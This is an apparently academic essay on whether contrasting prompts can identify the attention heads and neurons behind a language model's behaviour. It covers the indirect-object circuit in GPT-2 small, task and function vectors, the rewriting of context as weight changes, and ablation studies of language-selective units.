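Whether the behavior is present on a baseline prompt depends on how we describe the task. If the task is to prefer a name that occurs once to a name that occurs twice, the behavior is absent when Mark gives the drink, because no name occurs twice. If the task is to supply someone who could receive the drink, the behavior is present in both runs, since Mary and John are both suitable. GPT-2 small's name movers could be active on both sentences, and subtracting one run from the other would then largely remove them. That's what we want if we're studying only how the model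 handles the repetition, but it removes some of the relevant components if we're studying how the model supplies a recipient.

Even with a fixed description, we could judge whether the behavior is absent by the prompt or by the output, and the two can disagree. GPT-2 small failed on about 700 of every 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues gave it. The behavior should be present in these cases if we judge by the prompt, but it's absent if we judge by the output. Condition CR2\* of Craver and colleagues requires both ψin and ψout, so a failed run can't satisfy it.

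An experimenter who uses the failures as baselines, because they contain a repeated name just as the successes do, is sorting the runs by their results. She hasn't caused the difference between them by adding or removing a repetition. If a head is less active in the failures, the cause may be whatever made those sentences difficult.

The output is also a matter of degree. On the sentence about Mark, the scores of "Mary" and "John" will hardly ever be exactly equal. To say that the model favors neither name, an experimenter needs a threshold, or an average over many sentences in which each name appears equally often in each position.

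The model might also give the right answer in the wrong way. Kaiser and Krickel observe that an input and an output don't determine what happens between them. A neuron could receive a typical stimulus and activate its neighbors without the usual pattern of current along its axon, which is part of what neuroscientists want to explain. Likewise, a model might rank "Mary" above the other name only because she's the first person in the sentence. This counts as a performance of the naming if we go by the prompt and the output, but not if the naming requires the model to use the repetition.

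We could settle such cases by looking at the process, but we'd have to know the mechanism already, and the contrast was meant to find it. A better approach is to study the outputs more thoroughly before recording anything. Williams and colleagues recommend experiments that map unexpected behavior in edge cases, look for patterns of breakdown and test for other signs of particular algorithms. Here, an experimenter could reverse the order of the first two names, since a model that merely prefers the first name would then get the answer wrong. She could also vary the distance between the names and add more people to the sentence. Once she knows when the model succeeds and fails, she has a reason for counting some prompts as baselines.

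### Comparing two tasks

In many prompt contrasts, the model has a comparable task on every prompt. Jamaa and colleagues compared belief stories with photograph stories. Each kind of story sets off its own performance, and the photograph stories are the controls only because the researchers were interested in beliefs. Someone studying how models reason about photographs could use the same recordings and reverse the subtraction.

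Craver and colleagues note that whether an intervention counts as excitatory or inhibitory depends on the causal context. When an experimenter compares two tasks, replacing one prompt with the other brings about one performance and removes another, so a difference in an attention head's activity could be due to either change.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose we measure the activity of three heads on a belief story, a photograph story and a passage that involves neither task:

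| Head | Belief story | Photograph story | Neither task | Belief minus photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Subtracting the photograph story from the belief story picks out E and F, but F is included because the photograph story lowers its activity, not because the belief story raises it. With only the two stories, we couldn't tell that E and F differ, and we'd list both as heads that respond to beliefs. The passage with neither task shows the difference, though we'd again need a description of the tasks to decide that it involves neither.

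D disappears from the comparison even though both stories activate it strongly. It may help the model keep track of representations that no longer match the facts, such as an outdated belief or an outdated photograph. Removing D is right if the researcher wants to know what is special about beliefs. But if she wants to know how the model answers questions about what someone falsely believes, D is as good a candidate as E, and her baseline hides it.

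## Do instructions and examples in a prompt change the mapping?

A new prompt doesn't change a transformer's input-output mapping, because it doesn't change the weights. Yet people often write prompts to change how a model responds to the text that follows. Given "hot → cold, up → down, fast →", a language model that follows the pattern continues with "slow". Given "large → big, glad → happy, fast →", it continues with "quick". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without further training. It's the hardest case for the view that prompts only change inputs, since the two sets of examples seem to give the model different ways of responding to "fast" and to thousands of other words.

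### Splitting the prompt

Divide each prompt into a context c, the word pairs, and a query q, here "fast →". Let F(c, q) be the model's scores on the whole prompt. If we hold c fixed and let only q vary, we get a function of the query alone:

f_c(q) = F(c, q)

With the antonym pairs as context, this function maps "fast" to "slow" and "begin" to "end". With the synonym pairs, it maps "fast" to "quick" and "begin" to "start". F stays the same, but f_c changes. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses similar notation, writing f for the task that a context sets and y = f(x) for the right answer to a query x.

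So the argument from the unchanged mapping is correct about F and incorrect about f_c. But we can cut any prompt at any point and define a function of whatever comes after the cut, so the notation alone doesn't show that anything in the model corresponds to f_c.

The order of computation in a transformer gives a better reason to take f_c seriously. Attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions, so the running vectors at the context's positions are the same whatever query follows. Later positions can get information about the context only from those vectors. Once the model has processed the antonym pairs, its state therefore determines how it would respond to any query. Similarly, hunger may change how an animal responds to a smell without rewiring its brain.

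This state is large, however, because it includes a vector for every context token after every layer. These vectors carry information about the particular words in the examples as well as the task. Researchers have therefore looked for something more compact.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word, finding an antonym or naming a country's capital. In one example, the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and the answer is "Yellow".

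The last arrow comes after the query, so its running vector could contain information about "Corn" as well as the task. To avoid this, Hendel and colleagues first ran the model with a dummy query, "Plum", and copied the last arrow's running vector after one of the middle layers. This copy is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's running vector with the task vector at the same layer. If the model still answers "Yellow", the task vector must have supplied the task, because it came from a run without "Corn" and the second run had no examples.

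Averaged over the tasks, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was only 10–20%.

A further test kept the examples in the prompt but inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from examples that added "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the answer matched the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. So even with the examples in place, the vector mostly determined the answer.

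### Ten heads in GPT-J

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. For each task, they recorded the average output of every head (448 in GPT-J) at the last token of prompts with correct examples. As a baseline, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the pairs no longer followed a rule. To measure a head's indirect effect, they patched its average output into a run on a shuffled prompt and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

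They kept the ten heads with the largest effects across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. The heads are the same for every task, so "find the antonym" and "translate into French" differ only in what these heads add to the running vector.

Todd and colleagues tested a function vector by adding it to the running vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

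| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model gets right given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The shuffled prompts are also an imperfect baseline, because GPT-J still answered 39.1% of the queries correctly with them. Todd and colleagues note that a model can guess some tasks even from incorrect examples.

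The vector can also override the wording of an ordinary sentence. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym of x 2.4% of the time, and adding the antonym vector raised this to 52.7%. Adding a function vector in the late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers later computations and doesn't contain the answer.

Later work has used the same method more widely. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) builds a function vector for understanding negated sentences and applies it to sentences that were not among the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the attention heads that produce function vectors with induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time, and finds that the two kinds of head are distinct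 but correlated.

### What a single vector leaves out

*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that task vectors appear to encode abstract information about a task, independent of the particular examples. Other recent results show that this is only partly true. If it were entirely true, we could treat the vector as the model's representation of f_c.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-7B on tasks that run in two directions, such as switching a letter to the opposite case. With ten examples in the prompt, the model was always right. With a task vector in place of the examples, it was right 91% of the time when converting only lowercase to uppercase and 99% of the time for the reverse. On the two-way task, its accuracy fell to 55%, because it usually produced the right letter but often in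 the wrong case.

Dong and colleagues explain this by proposing that a task vector works like a single example, formed by blending the original ones. With one example, a simplified linear transformer can apply only a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose outputs are all multiples of one vector. Suppose such a matrix R takes x to y and y back to x. Then x and y are both multiples of that vector, so x = ky for some number k. Applying R to both sides gives y = kx = k²y, so k is 1 or −1. So R can swap x and y only if they are identical or exact opposites. The task vector did fairly well on antonyms in both directions (73%, against 83% with examples), and Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because antonyms behave roughly like opposites in this sense. The proof covers only the linear model, but the failure on letter case occurred in a real model and shows that a context can set up a mapping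 that a single task vector doesn't capture.

The vectors also depend on the format of the examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test, the vector was supposed to make Llama 3.1 70B respond to "salty" with an antonym. A vector from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French pairs mostly raised the probability of fragments of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The paper also identifies a largely separate set of heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation across formats. Vectors built from those heads favored "sweet" in all three cases, although across tasks they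 usually had less effect than a function vector from the matching format.

This is a serious limitation if we expect function vectors to represent the relation between opposites, but it's less surprising if they represent f_c. A context of multiple-choice questions gives the model a different mapping than a list of English pairs does, because its queries include the options and its answers are labels.

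A result about instructions is harder to reconcile with a single representation of f_c. "Map a country to its capital city" and a list such as "Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago" should lead to much the same answers for new countries. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from both kinds of prompt on about 50 tasks. On prompts with no examples or instructions, the vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt included only 4 shared heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B.

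Two contexts can thus set up nearly the same mapping through mostly different heads. A difference in head activity between an instruction and a list of examples therefore doesn't show that the mapping differs. Davidson and colleagues report that their method didn't find a common representation, but they don't claim that none exists.

An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed a different baseline. They used random token sequences, passages of ordinary text and instructions for other tasks, and averaged the results. As they point out, instructions for another task still indicate that there is a task, so this baseline may help locate what is specific to one task, while the other two may help locate whatever responds to having a task at all.

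### Rewriting a context as a change in the weights

There's a more direct argument that a context changes the mapping. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to the block's weights. If changing the weights counts as changing the mapping, then it seems changing the context should too.

The proof is short. Consider a block of attention heads followed by a block of neurons. Let W be the matrix of weights with which the neurons take their weighted sums. At the query, the attention heads pass on a vector a if there is no context and a different vector a_c if there is. The neurons' weighted sums are Wa in the first case and Wa_c in the second. We want to remove the context and change the weights by an amount ΔW so that the sums come out as though the context were still there:

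(W + ΔW)a = Wa_c

This holds if ΔW·a = W(a_c − a), and we can satisfy that by choosing

ΔW = W(a_c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa = ‖a‖², which cancels the denominator when we multiply by a. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of the single vector W(a_c − a), so this is a rank-one change, the simplest kind a matrix can undergo. Dherin and colleagues show that it's also the smallest change that satisfies the equation, measured by the sum of the squares of its entries.

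The proof assumes that a isn't zero and that the context influences the neurons only through the attention heads' output. The simple version also omits the step in which a real transformer adds the neurons' output to the running vector. Including that step requires also adding a_c − a at the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to a stack of blocks by making such changes in each one. In a ten-layer transformer trained on a regression problem, the original and rewritten versions agreed to about one part in a million.

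*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also extends the theorem, but leaves models trained on language to future work. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues adapt it to designs such as Google's Gemma, which lack the constant terms that the original proof uses to absorb a_c − a. They ran Gemma 3 without the prompt, recalculating the weights for every new token, and its scores almost exactly matched those of the original model with the prompt.

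### One new set of weights, or one for each query?

Both a and a_c in the formula for ΔW depend on the query, so the weight change for "fast" differs from the one for "begin", even after the same antonym pairs.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let the vectors have only two entries. Suppose "fast" gives a = (1, 0) without the context, and the context adds (0, 1) to it. Suppose "begin" gives a = (0, 1), and the context adds (1, 0). Under the formula, a weight change has no effect on vectors at right angles to the a it was computed from. The vectors for "fast" and "begin" are at right angles, so the sum of their two weight changes works for both words. Now take a third query with a = (1, 1). Since the sum is a matrix, it must add (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1) to this vector. Attention isn't linear, so the context might add (2, 0) instead, and then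 no single matrix would work for all three queries. Real models use vectors with thousands of entries, but the number of possible queries is far larger.

Dherin and colleagues draw the same conclusion, writing that for transformer blocks in general, no single fixed weight change seems able to represent a context exactly. f_c is still a definite function, because the running vectors at the context's positions determine it completely and don't depend on the query. But the theorem gives us a different altered model for each query, rather than one altered model that has f_c as its mapping.

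A fixed change to a model's weights can approximate the effect of some contexts much better than others. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) combined the weight changes for many queries into one fixed change per instruction and tested it in a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. On adding and multiplying short lists of numbers, the altered model without the instruction matched the original with it, at 100% accuracy. It reached 92.7% on translating French words, compared with 97.4% for the original, but only 47.6% on naming capitals, compared with 79.0%. When the researchers stored made-up facts this way, accuracy fell considerably if the test questions were worded differently.

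The theorem's generality is another reason not to treat it as evidence that examples rewire the model. It holds for any context, any continuous stretch of that context, and any weights, including those of an untrained network. By that standard, every word in every prompt would rewire the model, whether or not the model had learned a task from it.

The rewritten model also works differently inside. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the model never computes it. In the rewritten version, the attention heads have no context to attend to, and the altered neurons compensate. A head that attends to the examples in the original model can't do so in the rewritten one, so the equivalence preserves the outputs but not the head activity that a prompt contrast records.

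### A changed mapping is still not an ideal intervention

An experimenter who replaces the antonym pairs in a prompt with synonym pairs changes the mapping from queries to answers. This answers the objection that a prompt can only select a different input to a fixed mapping, as long as the behavior she wants to explain is how the model responds to queries given the example pairs.

Changing the mapping through the prompt doesn't help meet the requirement that an ideal intervention on a behavior affect a part only by way of the behavior. The new word pairs change the running vectors at their own positions. Attention heads at the query take in those vectors, and the answer follows from what the heads and neurons then do. The mapping f_c isn't a cause anywhere on this path. It includes the fact that the model would answer "begin" with "start", but "begin" isn't in the prompt, and this fact doesn't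 affect what the heads do with "fast". The context changes the mapping by changing what the heads do, or changes both at once, but it doesn't change what the heads do by way of the mapping.

Inserting a task vector can be an ideal intervention on the state that underlies the mapping, but identifying the mapping with that state wouldn't make this an intervention on the mapping as a whole. The task vector is one part of the process inside the model, so the experiment shows one part affecting another. The vector affects later heads, but it can't affect any head in an earlier layer, including the heads that normally produce it. On Krickel's account, inserting the vector intervenes on one stage of the behavior, which is all that account requires.

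Changing the context while keeping the query usually changes the answer too, so a head that behaves differently might be responding to the new task or helping to produce a different word. Two of Hendel and colleagues' tasks suggest a way to separate these two possibilities. In one, the model gives the first item of a list, and in the other, the last. For the query "c, a, c", the answer is "c" in both tasks, so if a head still behaves differently under the two contexts, the difference can't be due to the answer. It might be due to the words in the examples, so the experimenter should also vary those within each task.

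### Where does the context end?

The model receives a single sequence of tokens. Developers of chat models add markers to separate standing instructions from a user's question, but those markers are also tokens in the sequence. The experimenter has to decide which part of the sequence counts as context, and that decision can determine whether the mapping has changed.

Replacing the second "John" with "Mark" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can count as changing either the query or the mapping, depending on where we say the context ends. This choice doesn't affect the activations. If the context ends after "store", the replacement changes the query and f_c stays the same. If it ends after the second name, the replacement changes the context, so a new mapping applies to the query "gave a drink to".

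The choice should depend mainly on what the explanation is supposed to cover. An explanation of how a model finds antonyms should apply to many words, so the words should vary as queries while the instruction or examples stay fixed. To name the indirect object, the model has to handle both names and their repetition, so it makes more sense to treat the whole sentence as the input and not speak of a changed mapping.

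Evidence from inside the model can support the choice of split. Hendel and colleagues' dummy query is a good test. If a state the model formed with one query also produces the right answers to others, the split corresponds to a real division in how the model processes the prompt. The order of the text matters too. In "fast: give a word with the opposite meaning", the instruction comes second, so the running vectors at its positions can already depend on "fast". One can still define f_c, but the model may never form a state for the instruction that is independent of the query.

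Whatever the grounds for the split, the experimenter should choose it before she records any attention heads. Otherwise, she could move it afterwards to put the tokens she changed on whichever side suits her conclusion.

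## Do the heads and neurons that respond also contribute?

To learn whether the components that respond to a prompt contrast also help produce the answer, researchers have to alter them. They usually ablate these components and compare the damage with that from ablating other components. In some studies, the components that responded most also mattered far more than the rest, but in other studies, ablating them did no more damage than ablating a random selection.

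### Tracing the answer back through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues chose heads in GPT-2 small by their effects and then examined their activity. They worked backward from the final scores with a version of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence with a repeated name, but along one path, such as the one from a particular head to the scores, they substituted the head's activity from the three-name baseline. The other attention heads along the way kept their original activity. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had contributed along that path.

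Three heads in the late layers, called name movers, had a large effect of this kind. The more one of them attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score. Applying the same procedure one step further back revealed four heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John". These four attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some of those attend from the second "John" to the first, and others to the word after the first.

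Two other late heads also contributed to the output, but they worked against the right answer, so replacing their activity increased the lead of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

Every head that this procedure finds must respond to the contrast, because replacing a head's activity with identical activity changes nothing. But a head's activity can also differ between the two sentences without affecting the scores. GPT-2 small may have dozens of heads like this, and Wang and colleagues didn't set out to count them.

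A head may also respond to the change of names rather than to the repetition. If it copies "Mary" in one run and "Anna" in the other, its output will differ even if it attends to the same position in both. Whether the name mover heads count as responding may therefore depend on whether the experimenter records their attention patterns or their outputs.

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads that detect the repetition with output from sentences in which the earlier copy of the repeated name stood in a different place. This reduced the lead of "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the four heads that depend on this output. Changing the name but keeping its place reduced the lead by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore contribute mainly through where the repeated name first occurred. If their output also varies with the name itself, that variation has almost no effect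 on the lead.

### Eight heads in reserve

To check whether they had missed any heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once by replacing their activity with its average over three-name sentences. The lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail.

Heads with such large effects could be so dispensable because some later heads made up for their loss. Later heads compute their activity from the running vectors, which a knockout alters. Path patching held the other attention heads fixed, so their activity couldn't change. Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers knocked out and selected the eight heads that now had the greatest direct effect, which they call backup name movers.

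They also found that four of these eight heads closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one favors the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. An experimenter who recorded the intact model would thus have had good reason to suspect half of the eight. Wang and colleagues guess that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

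A prompt contrast can detect some kinds of redundancy and not others. Let P again be 1 for a prompt with a repeated name and 0 for the baseline, and consider two tiny models, each with components G and H and output Y:

- In the first model, G and H both work: G = P, H = P, and Y = 1 if either of them is 1.
- In the second, H stands by: G = P, H = P(1 − G), and Y = G + H.

In both models, Y equals P, even after an experimenter sets G to 0. In the model where G and H both work, H is 1 on the task prompt and 0 on the baseline, so the contrast detects it. In the model where H is a backup, H is 0 on both prompts as long as G is intact, so neither recording H nor ablating it alone reveals its role. To detect H there, an experimenter has to remove G and then examine H again.

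Redundancy extends beyond the name movers. For most of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues showed that the head contributes by first removing the other heads of the same type. Each head then accounted for at least 1% of the original lead. A complete check would require removing every combination of heads, and even 26 heads have about 67 million combinations. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations whose removal affected their list of heads and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two score differences were 3.09 apart, compared with an original lead of 3.56, so parts of the model outside the list can have a large effect once certain heads are missing.

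The 5% figure also depends on how one measures the behavior. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the repeated name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it requires the right name to rank above every other token, not just the other name. Knocking out the name movers could look more or less harmful by that stricter standard.

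### Sentences and strings of non-words

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, instead started by measuring responses. They ran ten models, of up to 13 billion parameters, on 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, the same contrast neuroscientists use to locate the language areas of the human brain. They counted each number in the running vector after each layer as a unit, so Llama 3 8B has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to rank the units by how much more active they were on sentences than on non-words.

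They removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units, starting from the top of this ranking. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the rest, three times for each model. Even the smallest ablation, about 164 units in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, lowered scores on three sets of language tests. The drop was 0.8 times the typical spread of the scores (an effect size of 0.8), compared with 0.1 for random units. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when 1% of its language units were missing, but still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of other units were missing.

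When AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the units on new materials, the units again responded more strongly to sentences, so the response wasn't specific to the materials used to select them. The units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language. The models became much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it expresses a positive opinion, but their performance on two tests of inference changed less.

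This is the best evidence that a contrast can find parts that matter, but the parts are numbers in the running vector, not heads or neurons. Each number is a sum to which every earlier head and neuron may have contributed. Ablating it removes all those contributions together, so the experiment doesn't identify which components produced the response.

It also doesn't show that the language units matter only for language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic. By contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model without its language units can't understand any question in words, so it fails at every task it is asked to do.

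### Narrower contrasts

The match between responding and contributing is weaker when both sides of the contrast are ordinary language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating the 0.5% of units that responded most to the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences lowered performance on a large collection of such pairs by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for a random 0.5%. When 5% of units were ablated, the drops were closer, at 15.17% for the selected units and 12.72% for random ones.

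AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that serve mathematical reasoning, by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and units that serve reasoning about other minds, by comparing belief stories with photograph stories. Ablating the top 1% of units hurt performance more than ablating random ones in only three of the ten models for mathematics and four for beliefs. They seemed to find units for beliefs in Mistral-7B but not in Phi-3.5-mini.

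Jamaa and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, then repeated these two contrasts on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, all with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They set the top 1% of units to zero, and as controls did the same to the 1% with the lowest activation and to 15 random selections. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics questions, removing the units with the lowest activation did significantly more damage than removing the top units. Removing the units that responded to hard sums also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than removing the units that responded to belief stories.

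These results are disappointing for the method, but they don't prove that the top units contribute nothing. With at most 11 models on each benchmark, a modest difference could go undetected, and ten stories of each kind are a small sample for selecting thousands of units. The control with the lowest activation is also hard to interpret. Numbers in a running vector can be negative, so a unit with a low activation may be far from zero, and removing it may be a large change.

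### Neurons for a language or a part of speech

*Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduces a score for selecting individual neurons by how concentrated their activity is in one or a few languages. Switching off the neurons selected for a language severely impaired the models' ability to understand and write it. That result predates current models, but later studies have continued to find such neurons.

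*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that used a statistical test to select the neurons in Llama 3 most useful for telling whether a word is a verb, noun, adjective or adverb. Ablating these neurons changed the part of speech 46.3% of the time for verbs, 22.3% for nouns, 59.2% for adjectives and 37% for adverbs. Ablating random neurons changed it always less than 5% of the time. The selected neurons clearly matter as a group, although the result for nouns suggests that much of the relevant processing happens elsewhere.

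Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked several findings of this type on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They, too, located neurons for particular languages. They first ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the output. They then ablated the top fraction and measured how well the model predicted text in each language. The ablations affected some languages more than others, but the direction of this difference reversed when, as a check, they ranked the neurons by how much their activation differed between languages. The neurons that respond most to a language are therefore not exactly the same as those with the largest estimated effect, and a conclusion about how languages interact may depend on which neurons an experimenter ablates.

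They also found that recorded responses can be exaggerated. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept separated it from others by about six times the typical spread of their activity. On examples that hadn't been used to select the neurons, the separation was only about twice that spread, and for several concepts it was no better than for made-up ones. We'd expect this when someone picks the best few of many thousands of neurons, because some will rank highly by luck. When Wu, Zhao and Chen forced a single highly selective neuron to be active, the model's text got worse but didn't turn to the concept. Adding a direction that combined many units did turn the text to the concept.

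Even how researchers describe a neuron's response can depend on the rule they use to select neurons. If they look for neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with the size of a number, they find only such neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen used a more flexible rule and, in every model they tested, found neurons that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range.

### Blood flow, bottom brackets and kidneys

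We can sort components by whether they respond to a contrast and whether ablating them alone changes the behavior. The philosophical literature on mechanisms has an example of each kind.

| Kind of component | Differs between the prompts? | Effect of ablating it alone | Philosophers' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds and matters | Yes | Clear | The turning spindle between a bicycle's pedals |
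| Idle responder | Yes | None | The increase in blood flow in a working brain |
| Standing condition | No | Clear | The bottom bracket that holds the spindle |
| Redundant part | Usually | Little or none | One of two kidneys |

Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's spindle, which one can turn directly to drive the bicycle. Like the spindle, the name movers and the heads that detect a repeated name contribute to the model's behavior, as do AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units as a group.

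An idle component and a redundant one both respond, and removing either alone changes nothing, so these results don't distinguish them. In the toy model from earlier, nothing depends on component B, but an experimenter who only recorded and ablated it couldn't rule out that another component had taken over. Craver and colleagues add that losing one kidney might show an effect if the system were heavily taxed. Interpretability researchers can similarly use harder prompts, or remove the likely substitutes as well.

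In a transformer, however, the order of computation sometimes lets us prove that a response doesn't contribute to a behavior. A head in the last layer adds its result to the running vector at one position, and no later layer carries that result to another position. If such a head responds strongly at the second "John", the response can't affect the scores at the end of the sentence, where "Mary" scores highest. It can only affect the prediction of the word after "John", so it doesn't contribute to naming the indirect object, though it may be useful for something else.

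Most cases are less clear. The lower-ranked grammar units and the units that Jamaa and colleagues selected might contribute nothing, be redundant, or have effects too weak to stand out. Nobody has removed enough combinations of units to distinguish these possibilities.

Even if people could perform a task without the increase in blood flow, as Craver argued, they couldn't perform it without any blood flow at all. Similarly, a unit's activation might rise from 10 on a baseline prompt to 12 on a task prompt, and performance might depend heavily on the original 10 but not on the increase. Setting the activation to zero would then impair performance, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the increase mattered.

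Wang and colleagues suggest that such steady activity could be important because later components may have adapted to a unit's average value and use it as a constant. Zeroing the unit would then disrupt them even if it carries no information. Wang and colleagues got erratic results when they zeroed heads and preferred to replace the activity with an average. Their averages came from three-name sentences and so preserved whatever was common to both kinds of sentence. This protects against false positives, but it also prevents their method from finding standing conditions, such as C in the toy model.

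Combining two of the contrasts gives a clearer example of a standing condition. AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units respond to the difference between sentences and non-words. Belief stories and photograph stories both consist of sentences, so many of these units should respond about equally to both. This is a prediction, because AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't report the units' responses to the two kinds of story. Yet a model that has lost these units can't answer a question about either kind. The units therefore respond and matter for understanding language, but are more like a standing condition for reasoning about beliefs. Which of the four kinds a component belongs to thus depends on the contrast and the behavior.

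The backup heads are only partly like the kidneys. Both kidneys normally work, and four of the backups seem to do similar work to the name movers all along, so they are reasonably like a second kidney. Others take on the work only when the name movers are missing. If the goal is to explain how the intact model names "Mary" on one occasion, a head that contributed nothing on that occasion isn't part of the mechanism. It would be part of an explanation of why the model still succeeds after damage.

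### How well does a response predict a contribution?

The share of responding components that contribute is different from the share of contributing components that respond. Ablating the components that respond most gives some information about the first share, but only for the group. If removing 1% of a model's units ruins its grammar, a tenth of those units might cause the whole effect. Learning about the second share would require ablating components that don't respond, and random controls ablate these only in large groups.

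In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a tenfold increase in the number of units, from 0.5% to 5%, multiplied the damage by about 13 for random units but by less than three for the selected units. This rough comparison suggests that the strongest responders matter much more than average, while the next strongest add little beyond what random units would. The smaller increase for the selected units may be partly because a damaged model can't do much worse than guess.

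Nobody appears to have published a full comparison that measures both the response to a contrast and the effect on the behavior for every head or neuron in a model, so we can't put a general number on either proportion. The evidence suggests that when the contrast is broad, such as sentences versus non-words, the strongest responders as a group are much more likely to affect the behavior than a random group of units. But if the contrast is between two similar tasks, the responses may predict hardly anything about the effects of ablation.

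Selecting components by their effects can also give a different picture of how a model is organized. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used interventions to find the components and connections that five models need for each of ten tasks. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and five its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The researchers found little overlap between tasks, even among the formal ones, although AlKhamissi and colleagues' results might suggest that the formal tasks share a common set of components.

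However, the components for one formal task often did better on another formal task than on a functional one. Sets of components that overlap little can therefore be partly interchangeable, which is another case of redundancy. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they use different units and tasks, and a response to well-formed sentences in general needn't be specific to any one rule of grammar.

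### What does a recording add to an ablation?

Suppose an experimenter patches a head with its activity from the baseline prompt, and the lead of "Mary" falls. She doesn't need a separate recording to know that the head responds to the contrast, because the patch would have changed nothing if the head's activity were the same on both prompts. If she instead patches in an average over many baseline sentences, she knows only that the head's activity differed from the average, which might be due to the particular names.

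Recording a head's activity on both prompts is more informative when a researcher has also measured the effect of setting the head to zero. A large effect could mean either that the head carries the difference between the prompts or that it does the same necessary work on both. Comparing its activity on the two prompts helps to tell these apart but can't rule either out. Like blood flow, a head may respond to the difference in one respect and, in another, provide something that is needed on both prompts.

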